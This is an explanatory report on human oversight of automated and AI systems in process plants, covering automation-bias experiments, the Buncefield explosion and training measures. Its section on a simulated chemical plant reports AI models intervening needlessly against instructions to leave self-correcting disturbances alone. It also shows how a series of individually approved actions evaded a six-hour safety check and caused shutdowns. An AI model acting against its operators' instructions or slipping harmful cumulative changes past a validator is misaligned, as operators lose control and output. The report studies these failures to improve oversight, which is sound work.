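An experiment in which the aid fails only once also tests only one fault. In Manzey's first experiment, the wrong diagnosis plainly contradicted the readings, and students without an aid had little trouble with that fault. People would probably miss more mistakes if the evidence were ambiguous, and fewer if the error were even more obvious, such as a diagnosis of low pressure in a vessel that was visibly overflowing.

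Repeating the failure in an experiment provides more data from each person, but after the first mistake, people know that the aid can fail and check more carefully. The results then apply to operators who have recently seen a failure, not to those who have gone a year without one. Researchers who study professionals often have to repeat failures anyway, because licensed crews are scarce and expensive.

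Researchers can get some of the advantages of both groups by starting with students and repeating the important tests with professionals. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has done this for ordinary control-room tasks. It sponsored three large experiments to develop ways of using beginners in a field that normally requires experts, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. A similar programme on wrong automated advice could use students to find which errors in the advice are hardest to notice, then test only those on working operators.

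Until someone does this, a plant should not use 43 per cent, or any other figure from these experiments, to calculate its own risk. It also should not assume that an experienced reviewer will catch every mistake. Anyone who claims in a safety case that an operator will reject a wrong diagnosis 99 times in 100 should be able to show results from the plant's own operators, tested with failures they did not expect.

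## What happens when a plant relies on fixed scripts?

If a plant cannot count on people to reject wrong advice, it can script the response in advance, either in software or as a written procedure. This leaves less room for hasty judgement during an emergency. But the plant then depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the script, who had to guess what would happen.

### How do scripts fail?

Suppose a rule at the moulding plant starts a standby pump whenever the cooling water pressure drops. The engineer wrote it for pump failures, but the pressure also drops if a pipe bursts, and the standby pump then sends more water onto the floor. The software has followed the rule correctly in a situation that nobody foresaw. The engineer can add a line about burst pipes afterwards, but no list of faults is complete, and someone has to test each new line together with the old ones.

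A good rule also fails when its input is wrong. If a temperature probe slips out of a moulding machine's barrel, it measures the air in the room, and the controller keeps heating resin that is already too hot. The reorder rule that still assumed a nine-day delivery failed for the same reason. A second measurement can expose such an error if it does not depend on the same sensor or data entry.

Two sensible rules can conflict. One might keep the cooling pump running while the moulds are hot, and another might stop the pump when it vibrates too much. If a bearing wears out while the moulds are hot, both rules apply, and the pump may switch on and off repeatedly. Engineers can resolve the conflict by ranking the rules, for example by putting safety above production, but they have to find it first. Nine rules make 36 pairs to check, while 200 make 19,900, and different teams may have written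 the rules years apart.

Staff may also assume that all is well when no alarm sounds. An alarm rule compares a reading with a limit, so it stays silent both when a tank is safely low and when the gauge has stuck at a low reading. The longer the alarm works, the easier it becomes to stop looking at the tank. This is part of what happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, in 2005.

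### The Buncefield explosion

*Buncefield*, a 2011 report by HSE and the Environment Agency, describes how a petrol tank overflowed. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to fill Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room. At 3.05 the next morning, the reading stopped rising, although the tank was still filling.

The tank had three high-level alarms, but all of them used the same gauge, so none could sound while its reading was stuck below their limits. The operators, whom the depot called supervisors, had got used to filling tanks until an alarm sounded. At 5.37 am, about two and a half hours after the reading froze, petrol began to spill from vents in the roof.

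A separate high-level switch should have prevented this by closing the pipeline valves and sounding another alarm. Staff tested it by raising a lever, which imitated a full tank. Lowering the lever disabled the switch, so a padlock had to hold the lever in the middle position after each test. The manufacturer had not made this clear. The installer's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. The depot's staff did not know its purpose either, so even a successful test could leave the switch disabled.

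More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, forming a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm button at 6.01, and the cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because of a spark as the firewater pump started. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

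The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, but nobody found the cause. The supervisors did not log the failures consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. If an alarm that depended on this gauge stayed silent, that was therefore weak evidence that the tank was safe.

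The depot also had much less protection than it appeared to. Suppose a gauge fails in one filling out of 20 and a switch in one out of 100. If the failures are independent, both devices should fail in only one filling out of 2,000. If the switch is disabled, the risk rises to one in 20. These figures are invented, but the Competent Authority describes the same problem. The unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the depot depend more on the other.

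Software could have detected that the reading was implausible. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour before the rate rose to 900. Even at the lower rate, the level should have risen by about 9 per cent of the tank's capacity every hour, unless tankers were drawing petrol off. A paper in the European Commission's Joint Research Centre collection describes a function that compared a tank's intended and actual movement and could raise an alarm if they differed. Apparently, nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The Competent Authority mentions only that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm for an unexpectedly static reading.

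The supervisors lacked basic information and worked long hours, so it would be unfair to blame the accident on their complacency. They could not see the flow rate in this pipeline, and nobody told them when it rose. Their one screen showed the full status of only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in seven days. The screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that. They had some doubts about the equipment. They used a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, and one of them had asked for a back-up switch. The judge who sentenced five companies over the accident was describing those companies when he spoke of "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach" to safety.

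### A script and AI models run the same simulated plant

A simulation can show how a different script, or a more flexible system, would handle the same disturbance, which an accident report cannot. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) ran this kind of comparison on the Tennessee Eastman plant, the simulated chemical plant that Ung also used. Alhazmi works at a technology centre of the chemical company SABIC.

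The study compared four ways of running the plant. Basic control used only ordinary control loops. Plants sometimes run this way because an instrument is out of service or someone has left the more advanced loops off. Full conventional control added loops that correct the mixture of raw materials and cut production when the reactor's pressure nears its limit. In the third arrangement, a script of nine alarm-response rules supervised the basic loops, and in the fourth, an AI model did.

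The script and the models received the same summary of the plant's state and could take the same actions. They could change nine set points, switch on the extra loops, start one of four prepared procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. They could not move a valve directly. Software checked every proposed action the same way, so differences in the results came mainly from how they chose actions.

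Each of the 13 scenarios lasted 48 simulated hours and was repeated with three patterns of sensor noise, for a total of 39 runs. In 15 of these, basic control was enough by itself and the right decision was to do nothing. In another 15, basic control led to an automatic shutdown. The remaining nine tested a change in product grade.

| System in charge | Runs without a shutdown (of 39) | Runs ending with the right cause (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Average production (cubic metres) |
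|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | Gives no diagnosis | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | Gives no diagnosis | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 39 | 3 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 26 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 27 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 15 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 25 | 12 | 1,058 |

The script prevented every shutdown but almost never ended with the right cause. The models were much better at diagnosis but still unreliable. Sonnet-5 at high effort named the right cause on its first attempt in only 10 runs, and reached the right cause and kept to it in 22.

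### What does a count of shutdowns hide?

The script could succeed without a correct diagnosis because one response worked for nearly every fault. Alhazmi tested five fixed responses on 64 harder disturbances. Switching on the loops that cut production when pressure nears its limit kept the plant running in all 64. In another test, a statistical classifier named the right fault only 52 per cent of the time, yet the actions based on its answers avoided a shutdown in all 16 scenarios.

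A wrong diagnosis still matters, because a technician needs to know what to repair. In their work on OperAItor, Vyas and Mercangöz warn that an agent may also identify a fault correctly but recommend an action that makes the shutdown happen sooner. A plant therefore has to measure diagnosis and action separately.

Alhazmi ran each of the 64 disturbances without the AI models under three patterns of sensor noise, for a total of 192 runs. Besides shutdowns, the study counted constraint-violation steps, the time steps in which the plant was outside one of its limits.

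| System in charge | Runs without a shutdown (of 192) | Constraint-violation steps per run | Needless interventions (of 135) | Average production (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 135 | 6.0 | 0 | 453 |
| Full conventional control | 189 | 3.4 | 0 | 565 |
| Nine-rule script | 191 | 38.8 | 78 | 545 |

The script did best on shutdowns, but it had 11 times as many violation steps as full conventional control. It also intervened in 58 per cent of the runs in which the plant would have recovered by itself. A manager who compared only shutdowns might choose the script without knowing how often the plant would be outside its limits.

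These results describe only one script. Its rules came from general alarm-handling practice, and nobody had adapted them to this plant. Full conventional control also follows logic that engineers fixed in advance, but they designed it for this process, so it did best on almost every measure. It scored zero for needless interventions partly because the study counted only actions by a supervisor above the control loops, not the constant adjustments the loops themselves make.

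The AI models were even more likely to intervene unnecessarily. Across the four set-ups, they intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, despite instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and an exact forecast of the next six hours without any action. Only one of the 40 interventions led to a shutdown, but caution also reduced output. Sonnet-5 at high effort produced 11 per cent less than full conventional control over the 39 runs, and during the dangerous disturbances it held the feed of raw materials about 19 per cent lower.

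The models' responses depended on how Alhazmi presented the data, just as a script's output depends on its inputs. In one scenario, the plant had to switch to a new product grade. The first version of the summary listed the target and the measured value but not the difference between them, and Sonnet-5 did nothing while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the grade in every run. An engineer who writes such a summary makes some of the same choices as one who writes a script.

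### How did safe steps add up to a shutdown?

The models caused three shutdowns in 156 runs, and every action that reached the plant had passed the software's check. In the clearest case, the raw materials were varying at random, and basic control would have handled the variation. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a complicated fault and took five actions in less than six hours, including a 25 per cent cut in production. The level in the stripper, a vessel that purifies the product, began to swing widely. Nearly seven hours after the last action, the level fell too low and the plant shut down.

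The check simulated each action for only six hours. To see how this can go wrong, suppose a tank is half full and an agent makes three changes, each draining it by another two percentage points an hour.

| Time of change | Level at that time | Total rate of fall afterwards | Forecast level six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 points an hour | 38% |
| 2 hours | 46% | 4 points an hour | 22% |
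| 4 hours | 38% | 6 points an hour | 2% |

Every forecast ends with some liquid left in the tank, so every change passes. The tank runs dry 6 hours and 20 minutes after the third change. A longer forecast or a rule about the combined effect of several changes would have caught this. Continuing to compare the plant with the forecast after the last action also helps, because the agent may not propose anything else that would trigger a check.

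The other two shutdowns followed a wrong diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve and changed several vessel levels before it corrected the mixture of raw materials. In the third case, GLM-5.2 found the right cause and took the right action, but half an hour later it changed its diagnosis and responded to a loss of feed that had not happened. A script would have kept to its first diagnosis, whether right or wrong.

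### Restraint and autonomy

Software can enforce restraint by blocking an agent's actions while the plant is forecast to stay within its limits. Alhazmi tried a cautious rule of this kind in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and four scenarios. The rule cut the share of time the model ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100 to 41 per cent.

A stricter rule prevents more needless actions but leaves more of the work to people. As with an alert threshold, the right balance depends on the costs of each. Four scenarios are too few to find that balance, but they suggest that a supplier who advertises how much an agent does by itself should also report how often it acts needlessly.

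The pilot also tested forecasts that left out the disturbance, which is closer to real conditions. Without the rule, the share of time the model ran the plant alone fell from 100 to 85 per cent. In the main experiment, the simulator used the exact state of the plant and every future disturbance, information that is not available in a real plant. Bad forecasts therefore cannot explain the models' mistakes in that experiment, but the models would probably do worse with real data.

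The study has other limits. It used one simulated plant and had no human operators for comparison, so it cannot show whether a person would have intervened less often than the models. It tested each model only once on each combination of scenario and sensor noise, so small differences between models are uninformative. None of the models is among the strongest available in December 2026. Stronger models may well diagnose better, but that does not guarantee fewer needless interventions. Sonnet-5 at high effort correctly named far more causes than the script did, yet it intervened needlessly more than twice as often.

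### When people follow the script

A person following a written procedure can notice that it does not fit the situation, which a simple software rule cannot do. But people can also open the wrong procedure or skip a step. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant after 30 to 45 minutes of training.

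The researchers divided the participants into four equal groups. The first had paper procedures and alarms without priorities, and the second had the same procedures with colour-coded alarm priorities. The third also had the priorities but read the procedures on a screen. The fourth had all this plus an AI system that detected faults early and displayed a shortened procedure for the current situation, with exact values for the controls. The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with software that had learned by trial and error, and it was not a language model.

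In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared each group of participants with the one before it. Every participant dealt with three faults in order of difficulty. First the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and then the tank's nitrogen supply did. The third fault affected the cooling and set off an alarm flood. Nobody could repair this fault from the control room, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator worked on it.

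| What the researchers added | The two simpler faults | The alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | Few differences | Fewer people let the reactor get too hot |
| Procedures on a screen instead of paper | Faster response to one fault, more consistent results with the other | No clear gain |
| AI procedures | Faster recovery and better overall performance | No clear gain |

The change from paper to screen seems to have mattered little. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between the paper and screen groups and found three significant differences, when chance alone would produce one or two. The AI procedures had a much clearer advantage in the simpler faults, but the reason this advantage disappeared in the alarm flood is less clear. The participants may have had no time to read the advice, or good advice may have made little difference because they could not make the real repair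 themselves. The flood also always came last, when they may have been tired.

Faster recovery may come with a poorer understanding of the plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the AI group reacted faster and reported a lower workload than the on-screen group, but was less aware of what was happening. The AI group's overall performance was also lower, which contradicts the other analysis. One possible reason is that this comparison averages all three faults, so the flood may have cancelled out gains in the simpler ones. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also reports better performance with a possible loss of awareness, but it is not independent confirmation because largely the same team did the work.

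Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) noted in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that some participants misread the name of an alarm and opened the wrong procedure. Some procedures called for an action without specifying how long to wait for it to work. People under time pressure then tended to act again at once, and those who thought an action had failed sometimes switched to a different procedure. A reference to a second procedure in the middle of the first also distracted participants.

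Participants with the AI had two sets of instructions for the same fault, a short version and the full procedure. The two sometimes seemed to conflict when participants tried to follow both, and people then stopped using the AI. Others used it only when they had no time for the full procedure. In the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none of them managed it. Even a short, correct instruction may not be enough while dozens of other alarms are going off.

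The participants were mostly students with under an hour of training, so licensed operators would probably open the wrong procedure less often. But a missing waiting time is a fault in the document and could mislead an experienced operator too, especially in a procedure they use once in five years.

### The case for scripts

A script is predictable, so everyone on a shift can know what the software or a colleague will do next, and the next shift can expect the same. Buncefield shows what can happen without a detailed script. The Competent Authority found that the written procedures for filling tanks had little detail and did not explain how to choose a tank or when, if ever, it was acceptable to fill one past its high-level alarm. Each of the eight supervisors used the alarms in their own way, and they sometimes let the level rise past even the second-highest one.

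The depot's head office had supplied better instructions in a Loss Control Manual, and the Competent Authority concluded that the explosion might well not have happened if the site had used the manual's systems. So the accident is evidence for written procedures as well as against dependence on alarms. It also shows that a manual is of little use if nobody has the time or support to follow it. Under the manual, staff had to list the safety-critical parts, but they had no real guidance on how to do this, and their list was inaccurate.

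Engineers can also test a script before anyone depends on it. Nine rules with one yes-or-no condition each have only 512 combinations, and a simulator could run them all, although the timing of events would add more cases. Such a test would reveal most conflicts between the rules. Engineers cannot list everything a language model might propose, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

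Scripts are also quick. An interlock can act within a second, while some of the screened AI decisions in the OperAItor tests took minutes. Written procedures reduce how much people have to remember, but Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, note that operators under stress often fall back on memory and informal rules of thumb instead of following the official procedure. This is a reason to write procedures that people can follow under stress, with short steps, stated waiting times and a clear sign that each step has worked.

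Vyas and Mercangöz want AI agents to handle faults that fixed rules do not cover, but they accept that fixed rules have been robust in well-defined situations. Like the validator described earlier, their design hands over control when the agent runs out of attempts. In their case, control goes to a cautious fixed policy or a human operator. Alhazmi suggests that when the plant stops behaving as forecast, control should pass to an operator or to fixed logic that moves the plant to a safe holding state. Engineers can work out that holding state in advance and practise it with the operators, even though they cannot foresee which fault will require it.

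## Which measures improve human oversight?

Handing control back to an operator works only if the operator is ready to take it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework developed from a research seminar, considers oversight effective when it reduces the frequency or severity of harm, including harm that people cause by intervening. Few experiments measure harm directly. Most measure whether people found a fault, how quickly they found it, how hard the work felt or which screen they preferred. A change often improves one of these without affecting the others.

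### Practising with a system that fails

One way to prepare people for failures is to let them experience some in training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this on 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students ran the simulated life-support system that Manzey also used in later experiments. They learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session and, on another day, to work with an aid that raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps to take.

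The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. The researchers told this second group which faults they had detected, so that they would all know about the misses by the end of training.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

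| | Students who were only warned | Students who also experienced misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The gap at the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance, although each group had only about a dozen people. The students who had experienced misses also looked at the gauges more often while the alarm was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

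The gap closed as soon as the other students had experienced a miss themselves. Training with missed alarms may therefore teach much the same lesson as the first miss on the job, but on a simulator, where an overflowing tank can't injure anyone.

The practice did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. By then, the trained group had experienced four missed faults and the others two, but 17 of the 23 students still ordered the wrong repair. Both groups had been opening about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. The students who caught the mistake had checked more carefully from the start, opening 89 per cent of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it.

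In an earlier experiment with the same simulated system, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses in training, and students who experienced them later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. But according to Bahner and colleagues, these students did not look at the gauges more often while the aid reported no fault. In each experiment, people became more careful only about the function that had failed.

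A plant therefore has to practise each kind of failure separately. After a drill in which a worn bearing triggers no alert, the moulding plant's analyst may start checking pumps that haven't triggered an alert for a while, but may still accept a wrong diagnosis on the screen, such as a loose cable when the bearing is worn. Wrong diagnoses need their own drill, and so do frozen vibration readings. The planner needs drills for other failures, such as a duplicate order or a delivery missing from the stock record, but drills can cover only failures that somebody has thought of.

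The effect may be less specific when a system fails often, perhaps because people then blame the whole system rather than one function. In Dixon's experiment, an alarm that was false in 32 of 80 trials also made students rely less on it when it was silent. Bahner's students experienced only two misses in training.

### How long does the lesson last?

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, first reported the experiment with 88 students in which an early wrong diagnosis made people much less likely to follow a later one. This fills a gap left by Bahner, who found that practice with missed alarms reduced the number of overlooked faults but not the number of wrong repairs.

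The researchers expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust in the aid and make checking seem less worthwhile. Because skipping a check seldom has bad consequences when the aid is good, the habit of skipping would strengthen itself. They expected a failure to lower trust and increase checking.

Trust in the aid rose for the first hour and a half among students who had seen no failure, then dropped sharply when the aid failed. A second failure lowered trust again among students who had already seen one, but by less.

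How much students checked did not change with their trust, even among those without an early failure. That group opened about as many of the necessary readings at the end as at the beginning and so did not become careless, as had been predicted. The students who checked more after an early failure did not take detectably longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. If that held in a plant, the extra checking would add very little time.

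But Reichenbach and colleagues' longest sessions lasted two hours, so they could not test whether the lesson lasts through months of work with a reliable aid. In Frank and Kluge's study, students lost much of a manual skill in two weeks, but caution about an automated aid may fade faster or more slowly.

A 2016 experiment found much less benefit from training with failures. Forty people trained for three hours on a complex simulated process, some with automation that was always right and others with automation that was right only half the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with a system that was right either 100 or 60 per cent of the time. The reliability of the automation in training had no strong effect on performance or complacency.

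The conflict with the other experiments may be smaller than it looks. People soon notice when a system is wrong 40 per cent of the time, however they were trained, and they have no failures to catch when it is always right. In Bahner's experiment, the benefit disappeared after one miss, so an average over two and a half hours could hide a similarly brief benefit. The 2016 results do count against the idea that training with a bad system makes people generally more vigilant. For a plant, practising with a few realistic failures on the simulator seems more worthwhile than training for hours with software that is wrong half the time.

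### Telling people to pay attention

Reminding people that they are responsible would be a cheaper measure. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) varied the instructions they gave to people learning to run a simulated process. Some instructions stressed engagement and accountability to encourage more attentiveness. After several routine faults, a new fault occurred just as the diagnostic aid stopped working.

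People diagnosed and handled this fault significantly worse, and the instructions made comparatively little difference. When the aid disappears, people need to know how to diagnose the fault themselves, and a reminder cannot teach them that. Attentiveness might matter more when the aid gives wrong advice, but the students in Manzey's study often followed wrong advice despite an explicit warning.

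The experiment also tested a weak form of accountability, a written instruction to students in a laboratory. A planner who has to explain a £30,000 order to a manager may check it more carefully than a student who has read a paragraph about responsibility. The experiment is therefore better evidence against posters and reminder emails than against making a named person responsible.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The evidence on instructions fits that conclusion, but training can reduce the bias without eliminating it. In Reichenbach's experiment, two of the 44 students who had seen a failure followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. A similar reduction would be worthwhile in a control room.

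### Fewer alarms or fewer tasks?

Another approach is to change the system rather than the people. A study described in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* compared two such changes, using eleven working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. Their experience ranged from a few months to 30 years and averaged about seven years.

Each operator dealt with four emergencies on a realistic simulator. In each, a large refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps while excess gas burned off in the flare. Each time, a different valve stayed open although the screen showed it as closed, and the operator had to find it while dealing with the rest of the emergency.

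The first change was an alarm clean-up, with software that adjusted the alarms to the state of the plant. It cut the alarms from about 250 to about five. The second was a "safe park" program, which carried out most of the routine steps for putting the plant into a safe state. It cut the operator's actions from about 120 to about eight. Every operator worked with neither change, with each one alone, and with both.

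| Change | Workload operators reported | Gas sent to the flare |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm clean-up | Lower | About the same |
| Safe park program | Lower | Less |

The researchers added up the gas from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve. Because raw material entered the plant at a fixed rate, the total probably depended largely on how long the operator took to find the valve. If so, removing some 245 alarms made the emergency less tiring but did not help operators find the hidden fault much sooner.

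That makes sense if none of the alarms pointed to the valve. A shorter list removes distractions but adds no clue. An operator who still has 120 actions to carry out also has little time to look for one, and the safe park program freed that time.

However, the comparison may favour the safe park program. The site had used it for about 20 years, so many operators had probably never handled a real compressor trip without it, whereas the five-alarm display was new to them. The operators also knew in advance that a valve would fail, unlike operators on an ordinary night shift. Chemical Processing reports reductions of 35 to 70 per cent in response time, workload and flaring, but the gains might be smaller for a crew that regularly practised the manual procedure.

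The experiment also did not include a failure of the safe park program. An operator who normally carries out eight actions gets little practice at the other 112, which is the problem Bainbridge described. A plant that installs such a program should have its operators occasionally do the whole procedure by hand on the simulator.

### What did nuclear crews gain from better alarm displays?

A larger experiment also found that operators liked having fewer alarms but did not perform much better. For the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in a full simulator in Norway. Each crew completed 16 scenarios, half simple and half complex.

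The researchers varied how many alarms the crews saw. Removing nuisance alarms cut the number by about half, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about three quarters. They also compared three displays: tiles with fixed places on the screen, a few important tiles combined with a list of messages, and alarms built into diagrams of the plant.

Every crew detected and handled every disturbance, whatever the alarm system. The number of alarms and the type of display had few significant effects on performance, workload or awareness of the plant's state, even under a fairly lenient statistical test. Those effects often depended on how complex the scenario was.

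The researchers concluded that all the alarm systems were well designed and that the crews had plenty of other information, which they used when one display was less helpful. But the crews also handled everything successfully, so a better display could do little to improve their performance. The result is therefore weak evidence about a plant like Milford Haven, where the alarm priorities were poor and the screens gave no useful summary.

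The operators' comments were more informative than their scores. They preferred the largest reduction in alarms and could not name any important information it had removed. Eight of the 12 operators ranked the combination of tiles and messages first. They gave up on the message list and used other displays when many alarms were on the screen. They wanted to see where the alarms were early in a disturbance, and the order in which they had arrived later on.

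They also preferred the software to move less important alarms to a list they could open when needed, not to a permanently displayed second list. They did not want those alarms deleted. Moving alarms instead of deleting them could avoid the problem Stanton and colleagues described, in which alarm reduction removed information that operators had been using.

An alarm clean-up can still be worthwhile, because lower workload matters on a 12-hour shift and the simulator sessions were too short to show the effect of months of nuisance alarms. Alarm priorities did help the students tested by Amazu and colleagues keep a reactor from overheating. But halving a plant's alarm count won't necessarily help its operators find faults twice as fast.

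### Warnings before the alarm

Software can also predict an alarm before it sounds. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, tested this with 61 chemical engineering students and a simulated distillation unit. Each student diagnosed some faults with ordinary alarms and others with a display that also showed which alarms were about to occur. The predictions came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms.

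Students took an average of 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis with the predictions and 144 seconds without them. They did not become more accurate, scoring an average of 0.65 out of 1 with the predictions and 0.70 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adhitya and colleagues suggest that the students received the same information sooner and drew the same conclusions from it.

The predictions may have affected stronger and weaker students differently, which the averages don't show. The top third of students by overall score were faster with the predictions and just as accurate, scoring 0.94 with and without them. The weakest third's score fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with the predictions. The predictions directed these weaker students towards more relevant measurements, but the students also opened fewer graphs before answering, about 3.8 per fault instead of 5.8. They may have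 used the extra time to answer sooner rather than think longer.

This comparison calls for some caution because the researchers formed the groups from the same scores they then compared, and each student completed only two scored tasks with each display. It still suggests that, before giving predictions to the whole shift, a plant manager could sensibly check on the simulator whether the least experienced operators diagnose faults correctly with them.

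The value of saving 20 seconds depends on the fault. In the earlier example of the vessel, the operator needs 11 minutes, so that would hardly matter. A prediction ten minutes ahead would be much more useful, though predicting further ahead is usually harder for software. If the diagnosis is wrong, reaching it sooner may just lead the operator to take the wrong action sooner.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

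Explanations have better evidence from a working factory than most other measures. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory, everyone available on one shift. In a task modeled on a real job at Siemens, each worker had up to 35 minutes to inspect 200 product images for defects such as missing or wrong components.

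All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI system's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the area where the AI system had located a possible defect. The scores were identical, so any difference between the groups came from the heatmaps or from chance.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

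| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Found the defects or lesions | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad. The workers still took about five seconds per image, so an explanation does not have to slow people down.

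Much of the gain came from workers no longer overruling the software when it was right. The software alone would have found 92.9 per cent of the defects. Workers with only the score found 82 per cent, so they must have passed some products that the software had correctly flagged. Workers with heatmaps found 93 per cent. On a measure that gives equal weight to defective and faultless products, they scored 96.3 per cent, slightly better than the software alone at 95.6 per cent.

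With heatmaps, the radiologists accepted more correct predictions but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones, though this decrease may be due to chance. A worker can compare the coloured area with the picture of a faultless product and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist may find a faint shadow in the coloured area that could be a lesion or nothing, so the heatmap does not settle whether the prediction is correct.

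By this reasoning, an explanation helps most when a person can quickly check it against something else. For a pump, the software could mark the frequency at which a damaged bearing would vibrate and show last year's recording beside it. A sentence such as "the pattern is consistent with bearing wear" gives the analyst nothing to check. Senoner and colleagues tested images and heatmaps, so their results may not apply to AI agents' written explanations, which can read well even when they are wrong.

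### Pauses, rotation and manual work

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures to keep people alert while they oversee AI agents. Developers would add deliberate friction, such as a pause before an important approval. Employers would enforce breaks, limit shifts, rotate staff, insert occasional deliberate errors and give people time to maintain their skills. The proposals draw on research about attention and automation, but the paper does not test them in industrial plants.

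A forced pause does not ensure that people think about the decision. A planner who has to wait 30 seconds before approving a resin order may read the stock record or may look at their phone. Mitchell and colleagues themselves note that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgements to slow, careful ones in the middle of a task.

Pauses also use up response time. If an agent asks for ten approvals during an emergency, a 30-second pause before each takes five minutes in total. The fastest pump failure in the OperAItor simulations stopped the plant in about seven minutes. A pause suits an irreversible action with no deadline, such as a large order that the supplier will not take back.

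Having the planner estimate an order before seeing the system's figure may work better than a pause, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Doing this for every order would use up most of the time that automation saves, but a plant could do it for one order in ten. It would then have to check whether planners became more careful with the other nine.

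Job rotation gives people a break from monotonous monitoring, and an operator who sometimes works outside will know what a healthy pump sounds like. But each new operator needs time to get a feel for the process. If that takes 15 minutes, the low end of Bainbridge's range, operators who swap every half hour spend half of each turn catching up. If they swap every two hours, they spend an eighth. Overlapping the two operators' turns would reduce the risk during the handover but require more staff.

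The case for very frequent rotation also depends on how quickly attention fades. Bainbridge's half-hour limit would support it, but the railway signallers kept returning to their screens throughout 90-minute observations, which suggests that longer turns can work when the job is varied. Neither finding comes from a trial of rotation in a plant.

Some indirect evidence supports periods of manual operation. In Frank and Kluge's experiment, one half-hour practice session greatly reduced the number of mistakes students made after two weeks. A plant could let operators control part of the process by hand for an hour each week, when conditions are calm and a colleague is watching. This would keep them familiar with how the process responds, but it would slightly reduce efficiency and carry some risk of an upset.

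Operators still need simulator training for emergencies, because an hour of calm manual control gives them no practice at handling a failed sensor or a compressor trip. Similarly, exposure to missed alarms in Bahner's study did not protect against wrong diagnoses. How often operators need simulator training is uncertain because the experiments on forgetting mostly used beginners.

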